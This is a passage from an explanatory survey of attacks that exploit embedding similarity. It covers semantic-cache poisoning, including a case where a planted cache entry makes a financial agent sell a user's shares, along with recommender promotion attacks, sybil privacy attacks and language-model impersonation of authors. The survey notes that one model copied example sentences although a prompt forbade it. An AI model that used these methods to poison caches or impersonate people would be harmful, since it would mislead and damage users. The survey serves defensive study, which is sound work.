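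A stricter threshold doesn't necessarily stop the attack. In *Similarity Is Not Validity* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, the attack succeeded 91.6% of the time against a small E5 encoder with a threshold of 0.90. The attacker optimised the suffix on the cache's own encoder.

Many attackers wouldn't need an optimised suffix. Wu and colleagues pasted the victim's question in front of a request for the false answer, and this worked 76% to 93% of the time on the three cloud services. A better encoder wouldn't necessarily prevent this, for the same reason as with PoisonedRAG. In Wu and colleagues' tests on GPTCache, raising the threshold made little difference until it passed 0.95. The attacker may have to keep repeating the attack, because entries on the cloud services expired after ten seconds in these tests.

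### An unwanted sale of shares

Agents can cache actions as well as answers. Zhang and colleagues built a financial agent with GPTCache and a tool for placing stock orders. An attacker first got the agent to cache a response that included an order to sell 5,000 shares. When another user asked a harmless question about market news, the question matched the crafted entry, and the agent sold shares from that user's account. Without the attack, the agent had given cautious advice and made no trade.

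This was a single demonstration on the researchers' own system. In a larger test of agents choosing between tools, the attack's hit rate was 90.6%, and the share of correct final answers fell from 87.0% to 3.2%. The language model could not detect the mismatch, because the cache saves money by skipping the model.

### Separate caches and secret salts

Giving each user a separate cache stops one user's planted entry from reaching another. It also removes most of the opportunities to reuse an answer, although Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how large that loss would be. And a user who had asked how to pause a subscription could still get the same instructions when they later asked how to cancel it.

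Another option is a salt, a secret string that the operator adds to every question before embedding it, so that an attacker can't calculate the exact vectors. Zhang and colleagues found that adding a salt lowered CacheAttack's hit rate by at most 21 percentage points. *Similarity Is Not Validity* reports that a salt blocked every CacheAttack entry. The difference probably comes from the threshold, which the later study raised until the cache rejected about 5% of legitimate matches. Raising the threshold in the same way without a salt blocked 95.5% of the entries.

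Both measures were much less effective against fluent questions that contained a false answer. Salting blocked 38% of one kind and 61% of another, and raising the threshold alone blocked 24% and 37%.

### A second check before reuse

Similarity is only a rough guide to whether a stored answer fits a new request, so a cache can check further before reusing the answer. Xin and Abouelseoud calculated that a perfect check on borderline matches would raise the share of requests the cache could answer by 20 to 28 percentage points, with the same error rate. A standard reranker gained at most 3.1 points on chat prompts and generally did worse than a simple threshold on web searches. When the reranker was trained on examples from each dataset, it beat the simple threshold in all 18 tests, by up to 6.9 points. But such training made performance worse on several years of real customer-support messages,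 because the traffic changed over time.

A safer method in the same study learned a separate threshold for each stored question. It kept wrong answers below 1% of all requests but saved very little, because it answered fewer than 4% of requests from the cache.

Checks for specific differences can work well on the differences their designers expect. *Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources* (2026) tested a cache for business data on 146 questions that resembled a stored one but needed a different answer, for example because they named another region or added a negation. The embedding filter let all 146 through and rejected seven of 54 paraphrases. Further checks then caught all 146. The test questions came from 50 handwritten examples, so real users may well ask questions that these checks would miss.

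Checking a match also takes time. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) avoids the delay by having a language model judge borderline matches in the background, so only later users benefit from an approved match. Its results assume that the judge never makes mistakes.

Liang and colleagues' cache checks the answer instead of the question. A small language model writes the first 20 tokens of a fresh answer, and the cache compares them with the start of the stored one. This cut CacheAttack's hit rate from about 80% to between 0% and 1%, while the cache still matched 85% to 93% of harmless paraphrases. Attackers who asked for the correct answer first and the malicious part afterwards still succeeded in 17% of attempts. The check is also weak against small false details, because two answers that differ only in a date can have nearly the same vector. In *Similarity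 Is Not Validity*, the check blocked only 37% to 39% of the fluent attacks.

That paper's own defence deletes parts of the stored question and checks whether the rest is more similar to the new question. In one example, a user asks for Samuel Blackwell's death date, and the planted question asks the same thing but ends with "1945". The two questions have a cosine similarity of 0.974, which rises to 0.996 when the year is deleted. A genuine paraphrase usually becomes less similar when it loses words. The cache rejects a match if a deletion raises the similarity and the deleted words also seem to have influenced the stored answer. The second condition prevents rejections over harmless additions such as "please tell me". The defence blocked 82% to 98% of the planted entries, depending on the attack, while rejecting about 5% of legitimate matches.

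### When a match deletes a text

Duplicate removal uses the same kind of threshold. A program embeds every document, links any two whose similarity is high enough, and keeps one document from each linked group. A question-and-answer site might instead merge linked questions so that all their readers see the same answers. None of the cache studies above tested duplicate removal on a dataset, so the risks here are inferences from how the method works.

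Accidental matches become more likely as the number of comparisons grows. A collection of a million documents has about 500 billion pairs. If one unrelated pair in a billion reached the similarity threshold, a program that removes duplicates would make about 500 false links. It would also delete one of any two documents that differ only in the text past the encoder's length limit.

Links can also form chains. With a threshold of 0.95, document A can match B and B can match C even when the similarity between A and C is as low as 2 × 0.95² − 1, or 0.805. With one more link, the similarity between the first and last documents can fall to 0.58. If the program puts the whole chain in one group, it may delete a document that is not close to the one it keeps.

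An attacker could try to make a deduplication program remove someone else's text by submitting a crafted text that matches it. If the target is published, the attacker can read it and knows exactly what to match, whereas an attacker on a cache has to guess what people will ask. If the program keeps the oldest copy, the crafted text has to arrive first, but if it keeps the newest or longest, the attacker can submit one later.

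A wrong cache entry eventually expires, but a deleted document may be permanently lost. Operators can reduce the damage by comparing the full texts before deleting and by keeping the removed copies. They can also prevent chains of near-matches by requiring every removed document to match the one that stays.

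## Can an item or a user pass for another in a recommender system?

If a recommender compared only texts, two products with near-identical descriptions would be interchangeable. Most recommenders also use records of what people clicked, bought or watched, which can separate products whose descriptions collide. The effect of a crafted description therefore depends on how much of an item's score comes from its text.

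### How text enters a recommender

*Adversarial Text Rewriting for Text-aware Recommender Systems* (Oh, Verma and Kumar, 2024) describes a common design. The system has a learned vector for every user and every item, and training adjusts these until they predict past choices. An encoder also computes a text vector for each item from its title and description. The system combines the user, item and text vectors into a score that estimates how much the user will want the item.

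A new item has no clicks or purchases for a recommender to learn from, so the recommender relies much more on the item's content. *Beyond Covers and Titles* (2026) studies recommenders that compute a new video's vector entirely from content. The uploader chooses the video's cover image, title and hashtags, and so partly controls that vector.

Some systems also describe users in words. Ramanujam, Alonso and colleagues (2025), in *Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed using Causal Language Models*, combine a member's headline, skills, job history and the posts they have engaged with into one long text. A fine-tuned Llama 3 model turns this text into a user vector and each post into an item vector. The system then picks the 2,000 posts, out of hundreds of millions, whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the member's, and another model ranks them.

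According to *SteerEval* (2026), an advantage of written profiles is that people can read them and may be able to steer their recommendations. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system on Instagram and Facebook. A language model lists a person's interests from their recent activity, and the person can remove interests or add new ones, such as "painting". Each interest then becomes a query to an index of item vectors.

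### How rounding turns a near match into an exact one

Other recommenders replace each item's vector with a short code called a semantic ID. *Recommender Systems with Generative Retrieval* (Rajput, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) presents an early example, TIGER. TIGER embeds an item's title, price, brand and category with Sentence-T5 and rounds the result to a code such as (7, 1, 4). A second network takes the codes of the items a user has chosen and generates the code of the item they are likely to choose next. *Codebook-Based Semantic IDs in Generative Recommendation* (Gusak and Frolov, 2026) lists Kuaishou, Taobao, Tencent, YouTube and Spotify among the companies that have adopted semantic IDs.

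The rounding uses codebooks, which are fixed lists of vectors. The program finds the entry in the first codebook nearest to the item's vector, and that entry's number becomes the first part of the code. It then subtracts the entry from the vector and rounds the remainder with the second codebook, and so on.

Suppose vectors have two numbers and there are two codebooks. In the first, entry 1 is (0.8, 0.2) and entry 2 is (0.2, 0.8). In the second, entry 1 is (0, 0.1) and entry 2 is (0, −0.1). Three items then get these codes:

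| Item | Vector | Remainder after the first step | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.82, 0.31) | (0.02, 0.11) | (1, 1) |
| B | (0.80, 0.21) | (0, 0.01) | (1, 1) |
| C | (0.80, 0.19) | (0, −0.01) | (1, 2) |

Items A and B have different vectors but the same code, so a network that works only with codes can't distinguish them. B and C are five times closer together than A and B, but they get different codes because they fall on opposite sides of the boundary between two codebook entries.

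This second effect is common in practice. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Semantic IDs*, rearranged product descriptions without changing any words, for example by moving the title to the end. The old and new versions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.99, yet an average of 38.4% of the items got a different code. Across the eight ways of making codes and three product categories tested, that share ranged from 14.0% to 73.5%.

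Items often share codes too. Zhang, Szymanski and colleagues tested two popular rounding methods on four datasets in *Faithful Evaluation of Semantic-ID Tokenizers for Generative Recommendation* (2026). Between 8.5% and 30.5% of items had the same code as at least one other item, and the largest group sharing a code contained 65 items.

Items share codes even though there are far more codes than items. Three codebooks of 256 entries allow about 16.8 million codes, and the datasets had at most about 50,000 items. If items got their codes at random, only about 0.3% would share one. But many real products are similar, such as the paper's example of a "Mini 3D Printer" and a "Standard 3D Printer", and rounding tends to give similar products the same code.

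The network gives items that share a code the same score, as *Gryphon* (2026) points out, so the system needs another way to choose between them. TIGER adds a final number to the code, so two items that share (7, 1, 4) get the codes (7, 1, 4, 0) and (7, 1, 4, 1). That number identifies the item but carries no information about its content.

Some shared codes are harmless. Gusak and Frolov call a collision harmful if it removes a distinction the recommender needs, and benign if it lets an item with few sales benefit from what the system has learned about a similar one. *Stop Treating Collisions Equally* (2026) adds that some apparent collisions are the same item sampled twice. A count of shared codes therefore overstates the number of mistakes.

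### Rewritten product descriptions

Most published attacks on recommender systems demonstrate only promotion, which means getting an item to rank higher. That is what a seller who wants more customers needs. Impersonation would require getting the system to treat the item as one particular other item, for example by giving both the same code or merging their listings.

Oh and colleagues' 2024 attack is an early example of promoting a product by rewriting its description. The attacker is a seller who can edit the descriptions of their own products but not the prices, the pictures or other sellers' listings. The seller can't retrain the recommender and doesn't know which encoder it uses.

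The attacker first fine-tunes a small language model on product descriptions, so that it writes in the right style. A second round of training rewards descriptions that raise the product's score. If s(u, i) is the score of product i for user u, and R(u) is that user's highest score for any product, training tries to reduce

$$\max\bigl(R(u)-s(u,i)+\lambda,\ 0\bigr)$$

where λ is a small margin. The penalty shrinks as the product approaches the top of the user's list and reaches zero once its score is above R(u) by the margin. Training therefore spends no effort on users who already have the product in first place.

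This calculation requires access to the recommender. An outside attacker instead trains a copy to imitate the recommender's scores and optimises against the copy. Assuming the attacker can see those scores is generous, because a shop may show sellers a ranking but rarely the scores behind it.

The researchers targeted 1% of the items in a dataset of about 10,000 Amazon books. The table shows the target books' average rank across all users, where a lower number is better for the seller.

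| Recommender | Original text | Rewritten with full access | Rewritten using a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HybridMF | 542.5 | 366.0 | 385.0 |
| UniSRec | 552.1 | 394.8 | 456.5 |
| AMR | 549.0 | 497.1 | 529.2 |
| FDSA | 550.4 | 514.7 | 540.1 |

Few shoppers would scroll down to position 366, but some books rose much further than the average. On HybridMF, the target books appeared about five times as often in users' top 20 lists as before, while on AMR they appeared no more often. Oh and colleagues suggest that AMR resists because its training included deliberately disturbed text vectors, and that FDSA resists because it relies mainly on the learned item vectors.

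An operator would have trouble noticing the attack from overall accuracy. HybridMF's average error was 0.76821 without the attack and 0.76816 with it.

Five people compared original descriptions with versions written by the attack and by GPT-2, and picked the most realistic. They chose the attack's version 32 times and GPT-2's nine times. Each person made 20 comparisons, so they presumably chose the original the other 59 times, which suggests the rewritten texts were believable but usually not the most convincing. Some also contained false statements, which could get a seller into trouble with customers.

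### Borrowing phrases from popular films

In *Stealthy LLM-Driven Data Poisoning Attacks Against Embedding-Based Retrieval-Augmented Recommender Systems* (2025), Nazary, Deldjoo and colleagues attacked a RAG-like recommender, which retrieves candidate films by comparing embeddings and then uses a language model to make the final selection. They had earlier attacked such systems in *Poison-RAG* (2025) by changing items' tags instead of their descriptions.

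In the newer attack, a language model rewrites a film's description with instructions to change only 10% of the words. One version adds emotional words such as "exhilarating", another borrows phrases from five films in the opposite popularity group, and a third does both. Borrowing from popular films is meant to promote an obscure one, and the attacker can also try to demote a popular film by borrowing from obscure ones.

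The table shows, for two embedding models, the average rank of the obscure films the attack tried to promote. "Final" is the rank in the recommendation list when a language model wrote the user's profile.

| Change to the description | OpenAI, retrieval | OpenAI, final | Sentence Transformer, retrieval | Sentence Transformer, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.53 | 7.00 | 21.01 | 5.27 |
| Emotional words | 28.65 | 8.25 | 33.00 | 8.00 |
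| Borrowed phrases | 28.54 | 6.67 | 29.23 | 6.40 |
| Both | 25.16 | 4.67 | 32.16 | 7.50 |

With OpenAI's model, the combined attack moved the films up about six places in retrieval and two in the final list. With the Sentence Transformer, every attack in the table made the films rank lower. The paper also tested user profiles built from a template. Including those results, promotion worked in eight of nine comparisons with OpenAI's model but in only one of nine with the Sentence Transformer.

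The paper concludes that the attack can also push popular films down, but in 16 of its 18 comparisons they moved up, and in the other two they fell by less than a fifth of a place. Several averages in the final lists are whole numbers or thirds, such as 1.00, 3.00 and 7.33, which suggests that they come from very few films.

The 10% limit may not have held either. In the paper's example, borrowing adds a 16-word sentence to an 11-word description. The added sentence also names the film it borrows from, which a careful reader would notice.

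*Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026) also found that minor title changes were not enough to influence recommenders built on language models. More successful rewrites added attributes that buyers look for, such as "waterproof". If the product is waterproof, such a rewrite is hard to distinguish from good advertising. In *C3H* (2026), the attacker edits an item's picture as well as its text, without changing any other items or users.

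### An invented phone brand

The clearest result on promoting an item comes from the phone search mentioned earlier, which ranked by text alone. Ben-Tov and Sharif gave their invented brand, iGASLITE, an advertisement that lists deleting your most important photos and setting alarms for 3 a.m. as selling points.

The table shows how often each brand appeared in the top ten for questions that phone buyers might ask, such as which phone has the best battery, before and after the researchers added ten optimised passages for iGASLITE.

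| Brand | Passages that mention it | In the top ten before the attack | In the top ten after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone | 114,900 | 77.5% | 75.0% |
| Galaxy | 13,700 | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| Pixel | 37,400 | 68.8% | 65.0% |
| Xiaomi | 212 | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| iGASLITE | 10 | 0.0% | 76.2% |

The established brands lost very little, so the invented one mostly appeared beside them instead of replacing them. It also kept its own name, and the search never treated it as an iPhone. The test used the E5 encoder, which is easier to attack than most of the other cosine encoders that Ben-Tov and Sharif studied. A shop that also ranked phones by sales would probably place a phone nobody had bought much lower.

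### Could an item take another item's code?

Semantic IDs seem to offer the best opportunity for impersonation, because two items can have exactly the same code. But no published test appears to show an attacker writing a text so that it gets the same code as a chosen item.

The closest experiment is *AlignPoison* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026), which attacked recommenders that generate semantic IDs. It added fake user histories to the training data instead of changing any item's text or code. In a preliminary test, 1% of the histories were fake, and each fake history showed a user choosing a popular item and then the attacker's item.

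Among users in a dataset of industrial products who had just chosen the popular item, this attack raised the share who saw the attacker's item in their top ten by 43.3 percentage points. When the fake histories left out the popular item, the rise was only 0.1 points. On a dataset of short videos, the full attack raised the share by 9.8 points. This is also promotion, because the recommender learned to show the attacker's item after the popular one, not to confuse the two.

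The simplest way to get a rival's code would be to copy the rival's description word for word, along with any other details the encoder uses. The encoder would then produce the same vector, which would round to the same code. A shop can easily detect exact copies, so a crafted text would mainly help an attacker who wanted the same code with a different description.

That attacker would need the shop's codebooks or a good imitation of them, and shops have little reason to publish theirs. A close match might not be enough, since Wang and colleagues' rearranged descriptions often got new codes even at a cosine similarity of 0.99 to the originals. But the match wouldn't have to be exact, because any vector that rounds to the same code as the rival's would work, as with items A and B in the example above.

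The attacker's benefit would depend on how the shop separates items with the same code. If it chose between them at random, the attacker's item might get half of the rival's recommendations. If it added a final number, as TIGER does, the new item might become (7, 1, 4, 1). The customer histories used to train the network would contain only (7, 1, 4, 0), so the network would probably keep recommending the original until the next training run. The shop's ordering system wouldn't need to use the code in either case, so a customer who clicked on the attacker's product would see its page and buy it.

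### What a matching user vector reveals

If two users have nearly the same vector, any item gets nearly the same score for both, as with two matching queries. An attacker with a copy of someone's vector should therefore see similar recommendations, at least where the system relies on that vector, and these could hint at the victim's tastes. *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) found that language models can infer private attributes even from the ads a person sees.

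But an attacker who builds a matching profile from public facts may not learn much. Suppose someone copies a LinkedIn member's headline, skills and job history into a new account. The encoder computes the new account's vector from the copied text, so the recommendations are based on facts the attacker already had. They might suggest what people with that career tend to read, but they don't reveal what this member has read. The member's own vector also reflects the posts they have engaged with, so the two vectors might not match closely.

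Recommendations based on other customers' records can leak private information. *You Might Also Like* (Calandrino, Kilzer and colleagues, 2011) describes an attack on recommenders that find users with similar histories and suggest what those users chose. The attacker creates several fake accounts whose histories contain the items the victim is known to have bought.

Suppose the system looks at each user's three nearest neighbours, and an attacker creates three identical fake accounts. If no other customer is closer to the fakes than the victim is, each fake's neighbours are the other two fakes and the victim. The fakes contain only items the attacker already knew about, so any new recommendation must come from the victim's record.

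This attack fails if other real customers resemble the known part of the victim's history more closely than the victim's full history does. *Collaborative Filtering Under a Sybil Attack* reports that the attack was effective on real data, but that the natural similarity between users may protect some of them. Calandrino and colleagues note that their attacks pose no such risk for a recommender based purely on item content, because it ignores other users' transactions.

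A related attack checks whether a recommender's prompt contains a particular person's data. In *Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Examples in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (2025), the attacker submits the victim's history with some items replaced by unrelated ones. If the original history is in the language model's prompt, the recommendations should change less than they would otherwise. The attacker must already know the history, so a successful attack reveals only that the system used it as an example.

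An attacker who obtained the victim's actual vector wouldn't need a fake account. According to *Encoded but Exposed* (2026), companies often share users' embeddings with outside service providers, and an attacker can train a classifier to infer sensitive attributes from those embeddings. Attackers can also reconstruct the prompts that some recommender systems give to their language models. The method in *Privacy Risks of LLM-Empowered Recommender Systems* (2025) does this, and it recovered users' profile details with 83% to 87% accuracy.

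No published study appears to have tested the attack that opened this section, in which someone writes a profile to match a particular person's text-based vector and then measures how much the recommendations reveal about that person. Research on fake users mostly concerns their use in promoting items. For example, *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2025) uses a language model to invent users who would plausibly like a chosen item, without copying any particular person.

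### What a matching user vector doesn't give

A matching vector doesn't give an attacker access to the victim's account, so the attacker can't read the victim's messages, use their saved payment card or change their settings. Websites control account access by checking a password or another login credential, and the recommender's vector normally plays no part in that check.

Even the recommendations may differ. Guo and colleagues' system at Meta never shares one user's supporting activity or stated preferences with another user. Two people who both add "painting" start with similar searches, but the system also looks for items close to what each has watched, so their feeds can diverge. LinkedIn's second model could likewise rank the same 2,000 posts differently for each member.

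A match also doesn't show that two accounts belong to the same person, since many people have the same profession and interests. Investigators trying to link accounts often compare writing style instead.

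## Can a matching embedding show who wrote a text?

A matching embedding can support, but not prove, the claim that one person wrote two texts. Investigators compare writing style because people have habits in how they phrase things. *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (Wang, 2023) lists several ways to express the same thought, including "We were unable to find an appropriate attendant for her" and "No one fitting could be found to tend her needs". A search encoder should place these sentences close together because they mean nearly the same thing, but an investigator wants to know which of them a particular writer would choose.

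Authorship attribution picks the most likely author of a text from a list of candidates. Authorship verification tests whether a particular person wrote a text, by comparing it with texts that person is known to have written.

Older methods count simple features. Wang demonstrates one on 17 candidate authors, using about 6,500 words of writing from each. A program counted function words such as "is" and "that", which carry little meaning but which people use at different rates. It ranked the true author of a test passage first, with a probability of 0.18, compared with 0.06 for a blind guess. After translation software turned the passage into German and back, the program ranked the true author third.

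These methods need a lot of text, usually several thousand words from each candidate and several hundred in the disputed document. The texts should also be of a similar kind and not heavily edited. Accuracy falls as the number of candidates grows. Wang cites studies that named the right author more than 90% of the time among 50 candidates and about 25% of the time among 100,000, which is still far better than chance.

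### Style encoders

A style encoder turns a text into a vector, as a search encoder does, but it is trained to treat two texts as a match if they have the same author and as a mismatch if they don't. Suppose Ana reviews a toaster and a novel, and Ben reviews the same toaster. A search encoder should place the two toaster reviews close together, while a style encoder should place Ana's two reviews close together. A close match from a search encoder is therefore very weak evidence about who wrote the texts.

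Style and subject are hard to separate because people write about their own interests, so a style encoder can do well in training partly by recognising subjects. One remedy is to replace the words that carry the subject with grammatical labels, so that "The toaster burned my bread" becomes "The NOUN VERB my NOUN". Zeng and Nini (2026) did this in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* for the verifiers that count words and characters, but left the text unchanged for neural verifiers, which are designed for ordinary language.

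Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested six style encoders on text written without any attempt to deceive. They used Amazon reviews of about 700 words by 2,144 people. The best encoder was a version of LUAR, a widely used style encoder. Its average cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) was 0.197 for pairs by the same author and 0.371 for pairs by different authors. If we pick one pair of each kind at random, the same-author pair is closer about 96% of the time.

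A threshold of 0.265 separated the two groups best. For the other five encoders, the best threshold ranged from 0.12 to 0.40, so an operator can't reuse one style encoder's threshold for another. The same is true of search encoders.

The distances for same-author and different-author pairs also overlap. If both sets of distances follow bell curves of the same width, about 7% of different-author pairs fall below LUAR's threshold and count as matches, while about 17% of same-author pairs fall above it.

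### Can a language model imitate a person?

People impersonated each other in writing long before language models existed. Zeng and Nini describe the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife Debbie and then sent emails in her name for almost three years. He noticed that she often used semicolons, and he copied the habit. Forensic linguists later found that he used them in a different grammatical role than she had.

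To see whether a language model would do better, Zeng and Nini gave GPT-4o samples of a person's writing and asked it to rewrite someone else's text in that person's style. The people to be imitated had written Enron emails, text messages or tweets. The prompts ranged from a single sentence to a long procedure in which the model wrote several plans and drafts and voted on the best. Six verifiers then compared the results with the person's real writing. Each verifier's score became a log-likelihood ratio:

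$$\text{LLR}=\log\frac{P(\text{score}\mid\text{same author})}{P(\text{score}\mid\text{different authors})}$$

A positive value supports a single author, a negative value supports two, and a value near zero supports neither. The vast majority of values were negative in all three collections, and the elaborate prompts did no better overall than the single sentence. The main exception was AdHominem, a neural verifier whose values were close to zero.

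Some verifiers even rejected the imitations more often than they rejected genuine texts by other people. On the Enron emails, LUAR's rejection rate was 69% higher for imitations. Zeng and Nini think this is partly because people reuse favourite phrases, while GPT-4o's texts were more varied. But LUAR also did poorly on the genuine emails by other people. Since a rejection rate can't exceed 100%, LUAR can have rejected at most about 59% of them, so it must have attributed at least about 41% to the wrong person, although nobody had disguised them.

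Alperin, Leekha and colleagues (2025), in *Masks and Mimicry*, got very different results. They attacked one verifier, based on a neural network called BigBird, with texts of roughly 250 tokens. To hide an author, they had language models paraphrase the text. The best paraphrasing methods changed the verdict from "same author" to "different authors" for 92% of celebrity tweets and 83% of fan fiction, while the worst did so for only 6% of fan fiction. The verifier still worked well on fan fiction until about half of the text had been reworded. Some paraphrases lost content as well as style, including one that left out a burst of light that makes the story's villains vanish.

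To test impersonation, Alperin and colleagues chose five prolific fan-fiction authors and rewrote other people's stories in their styles. They fine-tuned GPT-2 for one method, and for another they gave the model Mistral one to eight of the imitated author's stories as examples. The table shows how often a correct verdict of "different authors" changed to "same author".

| Author imitated | GPT-2, fine-tuned | Mistral, one story | Mistral, three stories | Mistral, all stories |
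|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 56% | 54% |
| B | 30% | 37% | 65% | 35% |
| C | 52% | 52% | 79% | 75% |
| D | 11% | 11% | 46% | 48% |
| E | 77% | 78% | 59% | 42% |
| Average | 44% | 46% | 61% | 51% |

The paper's headline figure of 78% matches the result for one author with one example story. The averages, which are still high, are a better guide to what an attacker could expect. The one-story results are oddly close to those of the GPT-2 method, so they deserve less weight than the other results.

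Gupta and Ishihara tested six newer models on the 100 Amazon reviewers with the most consistent styles. Each model was given three reviews by one person and wrote a new review of a different kind of product. At the threshold of 0.265, LUAR attributed 32.5% of Gemini 3 Pro's reviews to the person imitated. The rate was 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, 1.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast and zero for GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2.

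Gemini did well largely by copying. One reviewer had written "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part", and Gemini's version replaced only "fitbit" with "the developers". With each of the two prompts, its reviews repeated about 700 sentences word for word from the examples, although one prompt forbade copying. Gupta and Ishihara found only 58 repeated sentences when they compared the same people's own reviews with each other. An investigator who searched for reused sentences would catch many of these imitations, regardless of the style encoder's result.

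Most of the models imitated people with consistent styles more easily, so the success rates might be lower for typical reviewers. The single threshold was also lenient for this group, whose own reviews were only 0.131 apart on average, about half the threshold. On the other hand, the researchers ran the models in December 2025 and January 2026, and developers have since released stronger ones.

### Why the results differ

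Attacker effort doesn't explain the gap very well. Alperin and colleagues used small open models, and their Mistral method also used prompting without extra training. Zeng and Nini's most elaborate prompts gave no consistent advantage over their simplest one. Neither study had the attacker revise a text after seeing the verifier's score.

The choice of verifier probably matters more. Zeng and Nini ran the same imitations through all six of their verifiers, and the results ranged from strong rejection by STAR, a style encoder, to near-zero values from AdHominem. Testing only AdHominem would have led to a more pessimistic conclusion. BigBird may be another weak verifier, or it may have had too little text. It had about 250 tokens on each side, while Zeng and Nini used 2,000 tokens of known writing and 500 of disputed writing for the tweets.

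The studies also measure success differently. Zeng and Nini mainly report averages, and an average can be clearly negative even if a few imitations succeed. Alperin and colleagues count changed verdicts only in cases the verifier had judged correctly before the attack. Their cutoff balanced false matches against missed matches, but a court would presumably want far fewer false matches.

The kind of writing differs too, so we can't tell from these comparisons which cause matters most. A good test would be to run Alperin and colleagues' rewritten stories through Zeng and Nini's six verifiers. If most of the verifiers rejected the stories, BigBird would be the likely explanation.

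The studies disagree only about impersonation. Neither Zeng and Nini nor Gupta and Ishihara tested whether writers can hide their authorship, and Wang's example of translating a text into German and back fits Alperin and colleagues' conclusion that hiding can be easy. A writer who wants to hide only has to move the text's vector away from their usual style, in any direction, while an impersonator has to move it close to one particular person's style. A low similarity score is therefore poor evidence that someone did not write a text if they had a reason to disguise it.

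### Ten matches by chance

Even an accurate verifier produces many false matches when it compares a text with many people. Suppose a company stores style vectors for 10,000 people, and its verifier matches texts by different authors once in every 1,000 comparisons. An anonymous text will then match about ten people by chance. If the true author is among the 10,000 and also matches, the company has about eleven names, each with roughly a 9% chance of being right. If the author isn't among the 10,000, all the matches are wrong.

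The same calculation works with odds:

$$\text{odds after a match}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{\text{true-match rate}}{\text{false-match rate}}$$

If the author is certainly one of the 10,000 and nothing else is known, the odds for any one person start at 1 to 9,999. A match from a verifier that always recognises the true author multiplies those odds by 1,000, to about 1 to 10. If other evidence had already put the odds that a particular employee wrote the text at 1 to 1, the same match would raise them to 1,000 to 1. This second calculation works only if the investigators had reasons to suspect that employee before they looked at the scores.

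A false-match rate of 1 in 1,000 is also optimistic. At LUAR's threshold on the Amazon reviews, the estimated rate is 7%, which would produce about 700 false matches among 10,000 people. Under the same bell-curve assumption, reaching 1 in 1,000 would require a distance threshold of about 0.15, which would miss roughly three-quarters of the genuine pairs. Longer samples should reduce these errors.

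Linking accounts to each other is harder still. Ten thousand accounts form about 50 million pairs, so a false-match rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce about 50,000 false links. The errors may also be unevenly spread. If style vectors have hubs, as other high-dimensional data often does, a person with an ordinary style could be wrongly suspected repeatedly.

An embedding search alone identified few people when Lermen, Swanson and colleagues tried to link accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, to LinkedIn profiles (*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, 2026). A language model summarised what each account revealed about its owner, such as interests and background, and the search compared embeddings of these summaries. It therefore mostly compared facts about people, not their writing style. When the researchers required 99% of the proposed links to be correct, the search identified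 only 4.4% of the people. Having a language model reason about the best candidates raised this to 45.1%.

Those tests were easier than most real cases. The account owners had openly linked their LinkedIn profiles before the researchers removed the links, so they may have been less careful about privacy than people who want to stay anonymous. Every account also had a matching profile to find. Lermen and colleagues point out that when a match is unlikely to exist, any guess is probably wrong.

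### When the writer can test drafts

A false-match rate measures how often a text matches the wrong author when its writer isn't trying to match anyone. An impersonator who can run the same encoder can write many drafts and send only the one that matches best. If each draft had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of matching, the impersonator would have a 63% chance of getting at least one match from 1,000 drafts and a 99% chance from 5,000.

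A real attacker could keep each small change to a text that improves its score, as the attacks on search encoders do, instead of relying on luck. Those attacks put texts in first place that would never have ranked highly by chance, so even a false-match rate of one in a billion wouldn't guarantee protection against an attacker.

Versions of LUAR and STAR are free to download, so an attacker can practise on them in private. Zeng and Nini leave this kind of attack to future work, as do Gupta and Ishihara, so the low success rates in both papers apply only to imitators who get no feedback.

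Such an attack would probably work on a style encoder too, since it is also a neural network trained to give matching texts similar vectors, but how well is uncertain. The text would have to stay readable and keep the attacker's message, which rules out most of the strings that work against search encoders. The text might also match under one encoder but fail a verifier that counts grammatical patterns.

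### Resemblance and proof

The search for Bitcoin's inventor, who used the name Satoshi Nakamoto, shows that resemblance can suggest a candidate without proving who wrote a text. In April 2026 *The New York Times* named the cryptographer Adam Back as the most compelling candidate so far. Its evidence included an AI-assisted analysis of his writing, according to Quartz (2026). Back denied being Nakamoto and said that investigators keep finding connections because he has worked on cryptography and electronic cash for decades. In *What the latest search for Satoshi means for the crypto industry*, Roberts (2026) thinks the reporter fell for confirmation bias.

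Earlier analyses of Satoshi's style had pointed to other people. *无人知晓真面目的比特币创始人* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, says that even Craig Wright once ranked near the top. Wright claimed to be Satoshi, but in 2024 the High Court in England ruled that he was not and that he had forged documents on a large scale. A method that ranks candidates always puts someone first, even if the real author isn't on the list.

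Style analysis sometimes finds the right person. In 2013 it pointed to J. K. Rowling as the author of *The Cuckoo's Calling*, a detective novel published under another name, but the question stayed open until Rowling confirmed it.

For Satoshi, the strongest evidence would be a new message signed with one of the private keys that Satoshi used in Bitcoin's early days. A private key is a secret number with a matching public key that anyone may see. The signer's software uses the private key and the message to calculate a signature, which anyone can check with the public key. If someone changes the message, the signature no longer matches. Reading everything Satoshi wrote would not help a forger produce a valid signature.

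A style score has none of these properties. The samples an imitator needs are often public, and an imitator can learn from a near miss what to improve. The score isn't tied to a particular message, so an imitator can write anything in the right style. People also can't change the way they write as easily as they can change a leaked password.

A signature is also limited evidence of identity, because it shows only that the signer controls the key, which a thief might have stolen. 虎嗅网 adds that many of Satoshi's early public keys are already visible, and that a powerful enough quantum computer could work out the private keys from them. Even a valid signature from the real Satoshi would then no longer be convincing.

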